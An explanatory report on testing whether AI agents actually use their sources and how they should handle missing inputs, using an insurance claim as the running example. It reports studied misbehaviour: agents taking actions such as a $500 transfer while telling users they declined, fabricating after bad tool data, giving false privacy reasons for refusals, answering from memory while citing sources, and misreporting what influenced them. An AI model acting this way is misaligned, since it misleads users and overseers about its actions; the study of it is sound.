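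So answer rewards didn't teach these models to cite honestly, but they didn't create the problem either. (The researchers supplied the passages themselves, so the study can't show whether the agents make pointless searches when left to search on their own.)

### Taking the source away

A removal test checks directly whether a source influenced the answer by running the same task with and without the source and comparing the answers. A single pair of runs is weak evidence because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

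Suppose the system has everything it needs for the insurance claim, including the surveyor's full report and a covering letter from the garage. It usually decides to deduct the cost of repairing the old rust. The insurer runs the claim 20 times under each condition.

| What the insurer removes | Runs with a different decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 20 |
| The covering letter | 1 of 20 |
| The surveyor's full report | 15 of 20 |

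The decision clearly depends on the report. Removing the letter gave the same result as rerunning the claim with nothing removed, even though the log correctly records that the system opened it. But 20 runs can't rule out a modest effect, because 1 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

Leaving out the top row can be very misleading. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. With nothing planted, the answer cited that passage every time. With the words planted, the new answer cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, which would make the model look very easy to fool if the top row were missing.

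In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) turn the removal test into a rule. When a source points to a known answer, they rerun the question four times without the source. They count the source as influential if the model originally gave that answer but gives it at most once in the reruns. They count it as not influential if the model didn't originally give the answer, or still gives it in three or four reruns. If the model originally gave the answer and repeats it in two reruns, they leave the case unscored.

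Four reruns are enough for clear cases but not for close ones. If the model would give the answer half the time without the source, the rule classifies the source as influential 31% of the time and as non-influential 31% of the time, and is inconclusive the rest of the time. An insurer investigating a single disputed claim would want many more runs.

### When the answer stays the same

If removing a source leaves the answer unchanged, the system may still have used that source, because the same fact may appear somewhere else. If the repair cost of 4,200 francs is on both the invoice and the surveyor's report, the system can still get the figure right when either document is removed. An insurer that removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

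Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that long documents often give the same fact in several places. In one example, the answer to a question about election mudslinging, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The researchers took questions with repeated answers like this that models had answered correctly, and masked the place the benchmark lists as the source. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after this masking but were no longer correct once the researchers masked every copy they knew of. Each model's percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions.

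Removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. Which copy it read may not matter to the insurer if the copies agree, but it does matter if the law or the company's rules require the decision to be based on the full report.

The model's memory can act as another copy of a source, so the answer may stay the same when the source is removed. As noted earlier, leading models kept most of their accuracy on image questions without the images. Removing a source can also change the answer to a reply that the source is missing, which shows only that the system detected that the source was missing. Editing the source avoids both problems. If the insurer changes €500 to €650 in a test copy of the policy and the system still deducts €500, the figure came from somewhere else.

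In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six small and mid-sized open models by changing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and checking which version the model reported. Among the answers the test could classify, the models gave the original value from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of cases. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. In the four models that cited reliably, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims still carried a citation.

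The critics are therefore right that a model can receive a source, cite it and answer from memory. But for every model, at least 84% of the classified answers followed the edited source. Models usually used the passage even when they could produce the original answer without it. One model could do so for 220 of the claims, and it followed the edited text in 191 of them.

The edits have to be thorough and plausible. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the passages' titles, which left the true date visible and roughly doubled the measured rates. For one model, changing a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, and changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, presumably because the new date was less believable. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model reported the passage's value but said that the source appeared to be wrong.

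In the experiment, an automatic support checker did no better than chance at identifying the remembered claims. This is unavoidable in ordinary use, since a correct memory matches a correct source. But here the edited passages contradicted the remembered values, so a careful checker should have caught them, and the result is partly evidence that this checker was weak.

There is a faster version of the removal test that doesn't generate new answers. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) measures how much less likely the existing answer becomes when one document is missing, which takes a single pass through the model per document:

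effect of a document = log p(answer | all documents) − log p(answer | all the others)

This method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It is also a weak guide to where a claim came from. When Abbas and colleagues tested a measure of this kind, its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.67, not far above chance. Duplicate passages can also cause errors. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that credits the model's own knowledge when a passage has a below-average share of the total effect. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, so the rule could credit the model's own knowledge for a fact that was in both passages.

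### Asking the model whether the gap matters

Asking the model would take much less compute. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a missing input would change their answers. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, half of the evidence for a question. Each model answered, predicted its answer with both halves, and said whether its half was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both halves and compared the new answer with the prediction.

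The four tasks were naming a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, deciding whether a function is odd or even, calculating the maximum flow through a network, and answering driving questions from two sets of camera views. In the two mathematical tasks, the text and the image contained the same information. Testing ten models with each half of the input missing in turn gave 20 settings per task, or 80 in total. The table gives the median for each task.

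| Task | Answers that models predicted would change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Odd or even functions | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 settings, answers changed more often than the models predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The prompt may have encouraged low predictions, because it included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that instruction for two of the models raised their median prediction for film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%, still less than half the actual rate of 68.8%.

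A changed answer doesn't always mean the missing evidence mattered. The film answers were very unstable, partly because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. Among the eight open models, also asking for the self-assessment in the prompt changed a median of about 60% of film answers, with the same evidence. With the prompt held fixed, restoring the missing half changed 61% to 71%. So the film result may show that models underestimate how easily their answers change, more than it shows how much a poster matters. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. The driving result is better evidence that the missing input mattered, since the prompt alone changed about 19% of those answers and restoring the missing cameras changed 26% to 33%.

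The models' warnings were more useful than their reassurances, at least for driving. After a warning that the camera views weren't sufficient, restoring the missing views changed the answer in a median of 100% of cases, compared with 28.7% overall. For film genres, the figure was 77.6%, hardly better than the 70.1% expected from random warnings. Models also gave no warning for many of the answers that later changed. The median share with a warning was 58.6% in driving, 13.9% for films and 0% in the mathematical tasks.

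An insurer that asks "Would the surveyor's full report change your recommendation?" should take a yes seriously but shouldn't leave the report out just because the answer is no.

Models are no better at reporting what has influenced them. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to name any information they had relied on. Nine named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

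Training on the results of removal tests helped a lot. One open model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions) rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5. But the improvement depended on what the training covered. Training the same model only on users' suggestions lowered its balanced accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

### What each test is worth paying for

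| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | The content reached the context | Whether it affected the answer | Milliseconds per call, plus storing the records safely |
| Citation check | The passage supports the claim | Whether the claim came from it | A careful reading of each claim and passage |
| Removal test | The answer depends on the source, if it changes more than it does on a plain rerun | Whether the source mattered, if the answer doesn't change | Many extra runs |

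Testing a claim with five inputs takes 120 runs, 20 with all the inputs and 20 with each one removed. Removing every pair as well, to catch facts that appear in two documents, takes another 200. No insurer will do this for every claim, but it could test a sample whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It would still need the log for every claim, because a removal test on last month's sample can't show that a photograph failed to upload today.

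Whether logs are enough depends on how often a system fails to follow a source it accessed. An experiment could measure this on real tasks with complete access records. For each task, the researchers would replace every copy of one decisive value with a plausible alternative, such as a different customer's share. They would then count how often the system kept to the old decision, with unedited runs for comparison. The agents should do their own searching, and the tasks should include private documents with both common and unusual values. If current systems followed 99 in 100 such edits, a log and a citation check would be enough for most purposes, but if they followed only nine in ten, anyone relying on a complete log would wrongly assume that the system had followed the source in about one decision in ten.

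The existing results come mostly from small open models answering questions about Wikipedia, the kind of material they are most able to answer from memory. A system should be less able to recall the terms of a private policy, and is very unlikely to produce an unusual figure from memory. If the policy sets the customer's share at €437 and the system deducts €437, it almost certainly got the number from one of its documents. A deduction of €500 is much weaker evidence because €500 is a common value, so an insurer should focus its removal tests on figures like that.

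## Whether to stop or to answer with the gap stated

Suppose the insurer's system has the current policy, the surveyor's full report and a recent exchange rate in its context, but the manifest shows that the photograph never arrived. The system can stop and wait for it, or recommend a payment and state that it hasn't seen the photograph.

The case for stopping is that a recommendation easily becomes a decision. A claims handler with 80 files to clear may approve the amount without reading the caveat under it, and a program that pays claims automatically won't read it at all. Recovering a payment is much harder than waiting a day to make it. A stalled claim also gives someone a reason to check the upload service.

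The case for continuing is that most of the work doesn't depend on the photograph. The system can convert the invoice, deduct the customer's share and allow for the rust, leaving the handler with one open question instead of a blank file. People also lose patience with a system that stops too often, and staff who see ten pointless stops for every useful one may start overriding them all or switch the check off. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, warn that too many questions frustrate users, though their experiments apply a fixed penalty per question and don't measure how real people react.

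GPT-6 Astra combines the two: it is meant to fill routine gaps and ask about important ones. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. OpenAI claims that if nobody replies, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. An insurance system built this way would ask the driver for the photograph, prepare the rest of the calculation and hold the payment. This avoids much of the delay caused by stopping, but only works if the model can distinguish routine gaps from consequential ones. OpenAI gives no figure in its announcement for how often Astra does this correctly.

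OpenAI also tests for too much caution. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it measures, presumably because a model can look diligent by asking for permission it already has while leaving the work undone. To estimate how common deceptive behaviours would be after release, OpenAI took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It concluded that the release was unlikely to increase these behaviours very significantly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which evaluates this kind of test, names realistic simulation of tool replies as a central difficulty, so conversations with failed tools may be among the hardest to replay.

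A model can also ask too few questions. The same card reports that, in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. It was more precise when the user had already supplied enough, but worse at asking when information might be missing. OpenAI doesn't connect this to the test for unnecessary confirmations, but a developer who trains a model to ask fewer pointless questions should check that it still asks the necessary ones.

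### A rule for deciding

Whether to stop depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance that the missing input would change the decision, L the loss if it would have and the system went ahead anyway, and C the cost of stopping. The system should stop when

p × L > C.

Suppose that photographs would change one decision in ten, that the insurer overpays by €3,000 in each of those cases if the system continues without them, and that the delay from stopping costs €40 in staff time and goodwill. (These figures are invented.) The expected loss from continuing is 0.1 × €3,000 = €300, well above €40, so the system should stop. If the missing input were the receipt for a €200 rental car, with the same one in ten chance of changing the decision, the expected loss would be €20, so the system should continue and state the gap.

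This is a simple case of the *value of information*, an idea from decision theory that Dong and colleagues trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). Their agent considers each possible answer to a question, works out how good its best action would be after that answer, and averages the results by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of acting at once and the cost of asking, and asks only if something is left. For the photograph, the calculation is

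0.9 × €0 + 0.1 × €3,000 − €40 = €260.

The agent used a language model to estimate the probabilities. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, which ignores how much is at stake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that uses a similar rule with one that seeks as much information as possible. The two approaches can differ a lot. For example, a system may not know the car's colour, but learning it wouldn't change the payment, so only the second agent would have a reason to ask.

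The rule assumes that stopping will produce the photograph. If the driver has deleted it and the garage has already repaired the car, stopping might produce it only one time in ten. The expected benefit of stopping is then €30, which is less than the delay costs.

The expected loss from continuing also depends on who reads the stated gap. If a handler reads it and holds the payment in eight out of ten cases where the photograph matters, the loss falls from €300 to €60. If software pays the claim automatically, the loss stays at €300 however clearly the system states the gap.

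### Why the chance is hard to know

An insurer can estimate L and C from its accounts, but p depends on what the photograph would have shown. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for whether agents ask people for the facts that matter, avoids this difficulty by turning each decision into an optimisation problem. A solver with the true facts can then calculate exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best plan. No such solver exists for an insurance claim. Asking the model isn't a good substitute, because Javadov and colleagues found that models nearly always underestimated how often a missing input would change their answers.

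The insurer could instead take past claims that had photographs, run each with and without the photograph, and count how many decisions changed. If 20 out of 200 changed, p would be about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 15%. That is precise enough, because under the rule, stopping is better whenever p is above 40 / 3,000, or 1.3%. But the same test can't easily show that continuing is safe, because even if none of the 200 decisions changed, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

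Past claims with photographs may also be the wrong comparison. Some drivers don't send a photograph because it would hurt their claim, so missing photographs could matter more often than the ones that arrived.

Some inputs should be mandatory whatever the sum comes to. The sum includes only the losses someone entered. If the photograph would show extra damage and entitle the driver to another €3,000, the insurer saves money by not seeing it, and a sum based on the insurer's own losses would favour continuing without it. The sum also treats each claim on its own. If drivers learn that the insurer pays without photographs, fewer will send them, and dishonest drivers have the most reason not to. For some losses, nobody could defend a figure. A hospital system that recommends drugs shouldn't estimate whether a patient's allergy record is worth waiting for.

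A person should mark such inputs as mandatory in the manifest before the run. Software can then hold the decision until the inputs arrive or a named person approves an exception. OpenAI made a similar division when it trained GPT-5.4 to operate computers. OpenAI's policy covers high-risk actions, and developers can supply their own confirmation rules.

### When to try again

A system should usually try to get the input some other way before it stops. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a failed tool: retry it, switch to an alternative, or stop and escalate when no other option remains. The right choice depends partly on whether the fault is temporary, which an agent often can't tell.

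*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this, using 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools and breaking a tool on whichever route the agent took. The faults could be permanent or disappear after the first call, and they could produce an error message or plausible but wrong data. An agent counted as recovering if it retried the call after a temporary fault, found another route, or stopped when the task had become impossible. The average recovery rates below are for prompts that warned that tools might fail and outlined what to do.

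| What the tool returned | Passing fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible wrong data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents handled a fault well if it came with an error message and a second call would fix it. They did much worse when they had to change the plan or give up. The warning in the prompt helped a lot. When a fault was temporary and came with an error message, the warning raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed from 49.0% to 75.5%, close to the 77.0% it completed when nothing failed. Model size helped recovery less. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults but only 5 points in recovery.

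Agents also retry by default. According to *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents called the same tool again after a first failure in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. One or two retries are sensible, but an agent facing a permanent fault can waste many calls, so software should limit retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions an add-on for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times.

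A limit on retries won't prevent most fabrication, though. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents recovered correctly only 19% to 68% of the time, and that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. These fabrications arose when an agent accepted bad data the first time it saw the data, before any retry.

Researchers find it hard to reward stopping for much the same reason that the insurer finds it hard to allow it. Bench2Robust's test of task success concentrates on tasks that agents can still solve, because existing scoring programs give no credit for correctly stopping on an impossible one. The researchers didn't add a reward for stopping because they were concerned that agents would learn to give up too early.

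### Agents that act first and object afterwards

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents both act when they should and stop when they should. It contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. An agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask a question in the other. In one pair, the agent is asked to confirm that a policy file is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's own data gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks in a pair right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

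The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, meaning it succeeded on the task it should complete and stopped on the one it shouldn't. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and stopped on 59.1% of those they shouldn't. If the two skills were unrelated, models would get about 0.806 × 0.591 = 47.6% of pairs right, which is close to the actual average of 45.7%. So an agent's skill at a task is a poor guide to whether it will stop when it should.

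Models were best at noticing a missing tool, getting 67% of pairs right. They got about 56% right when a tool failed and only 28% when the evidence conflicted, as in the 2024 policy example. An outdated insurance policy is likely to be similarly hard.

The stakes made little difference. Models stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. A model that weighed losses as the rule requires should have been noticeably more careful with the first group.

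The ways in which agents failed to stop have very different consequences.

| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Withheld the action and refused or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Carried on as though nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Withheld the action but never clearly declined | 17.8% |
| Took the action and told the user that it had declined | 2.6% |

The silent halts did no direct damage, but they left the user not knowing what to fix. The behavior in the last row is the most dangerous, because a user who thinks the action never happened has no reason to undo it. It was also much more common in some models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which did it in roughly one in ten of the runs where they should have withheld an action. In one task, both made a $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing.

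In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's reply, so detecting a gap is not enough. In the insurance system, the program that makes payments should block payment while a mandatory input is missing, whatever the model recommends.

Each model attempted each task only once, and a language model judged the replies. Liu and colleagues counted only a refusal or a question as stopping, so their results can't show how useful a partial answer with a stated gap would have been.

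### False reasons for stopping

A system can also stop and give the wrong reason. Singh tested whether ordinary safety instructions encourage this. Singh gave four older models, including GPT-4o, 30 routine requests for company data, and every tool returned a success status but no usable data. Singh ran the requests once with neutral instructions and once with added lines telling the model to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information.

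The added lines raised the rate of unfaithful refusals from 0.25% (1 of 396 valid runs) to 3.95% (15 of 380). In one of these refusals, the model cited "privacy and security protocols" as its reason for not supplying a patient's allergy history, but no rule restricted that record. The tool had returned no usable data.

The rate of false reasons averages about 4%, but it is much higher for medical records. Only two of the 30 requests asked for a medical record, yet those two account for 9 of the 15 cases. With four models and four kinds of failure, they produced at most 32 runs, so at least 28% of those runs ended with a false reason. The tools for financial and operational data produced no such cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the problem is concentrated where a privacy rule sounds most plausible.

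Such a refusal misleads the user, who may apply for permission that nobody requires. It also misleads the company, which sees a model apparently following its rules and may not realize that a tool needs repair. But Singh's experiment doesn't show that the models refused in order to hide a failure, because every tool was broken. The same models might have refused to share a medical record even if the tool had returned one. Repeating the test with working tools would distinguish between the two explanations.

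Singh proposes flagging any answer that uses words such as "privacy" or "restricted" after an unusable payload. On the neutral runs, this raised no false alarms but missed the one unfaithful refusal, which cited the limits of the model's functions instead of a policy. A stricter approach would require the model to name the rule behind every policy refusal and have software check that the rule exists.

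### What a failure report must contain

The system needs to report the gap whether it stops or continues. A vague report for the insurance claim might read, "Some information could not be processed. Please review this recommendation carefully." The handler can't tell from this what is missing, and would have to recheck the whole claim or ignore the warning. A precise report has six parts.

| Part | Report for the missing photograph |
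|---|---|
| The input | Photograph of the damage, rear-left.jpg |
| The step that failed | Delivery: the upload service received the file name but no image data |
| What the system tried | It requested the file twice more, at 10:02 and 10:05, with the same result |
| Any substitute used | The surveyor's written description of the damage |
| Conclusions affected | That the damage fits a rear impact, and therefore the amount payable. The currency conversion and the customer's share don't depend on the photograph |
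| What the user can do | Ask the driver to send the photograph again, or ask the garage for its copy |

A status line such as "retrieval_status: FAILED" is enough for a program to block an answer, but the handler still has to work out which step failed, what was already tried, and which conclusions are affected. An engineer can use the failed step to see where to look, and a list of attempts saves the handler from repeating them. The list of affected conclusions is probably the most useful, because it lets people rely on everything else.

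Software can fill in the first three parts from the manifest and the log, which is safer than having the model recall them. The model will usually have to work out which conclusions depend on the photograph, and it may miss some. For routine claims, the insurer can write those links down in advance.

The report must also keep three situations apart. Suppose the system checks whether the driver has made an earlier claim. "Not found" means that it searched and got no match. "Not searched" means that no search ran. "Could not open" means that the system located a record but couldn't read it. All three could end up in an answer as "no earlier claims available", but they support very different conclusions. If 10% of drivers have an earlier claim, and the search finds nine in ten of the claims that exist, then the chance that this driver has one is:

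- **Not found:** (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%
- **Not searched:** still 10%
- **Could not open:** close to 100%, if the unreadable record is an earlier claim in her name

The handler can usually accept the result in the first case, should run the search in the second, and needs someone to repair or resend the file in the third.

### Keeping the report with the answer

Even when an agent reports a missing input, later agents can drop that information before anyone acts on it. One agent may write that the damage fits a rear impact, according to the surveyor's description, and that the photograph is missing. A second agent shortens this to "damage fits a rear impact", and a third approves the payment. Each step looks reasonable, but the third agent cannot tell that anything was missing.

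Summaries leave things out, and caveats are easy to cut. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in long coding sessions, where each summary of earlier work can drop details about why a fix failed. Its remedy for Astra is to keep notes and leave the earlier text searchable. Hirsch and colleagues found that the agent writing AI-Q's final reports often dropped citations, and there is little reason to think warnings fare better. If a warning had a 90% chance of surviving each handover, about 66% of warnings would survive four handovers (0.9⁴).

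So software should store the report of the gap as a separate field, attach it to each conclusion it affects, and copy it to anything later agents build on those conclusions. The payment program can then check the field without interpreting a summary. The text should also state the gap, because a person may see only the text and because the wording affects what the next agent does, as it did with search refusals.

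If the photograph arrives later, an agent should redo the affected conclusions before deleting its report that the photograph was missing, because the existing recommendation was written without it.
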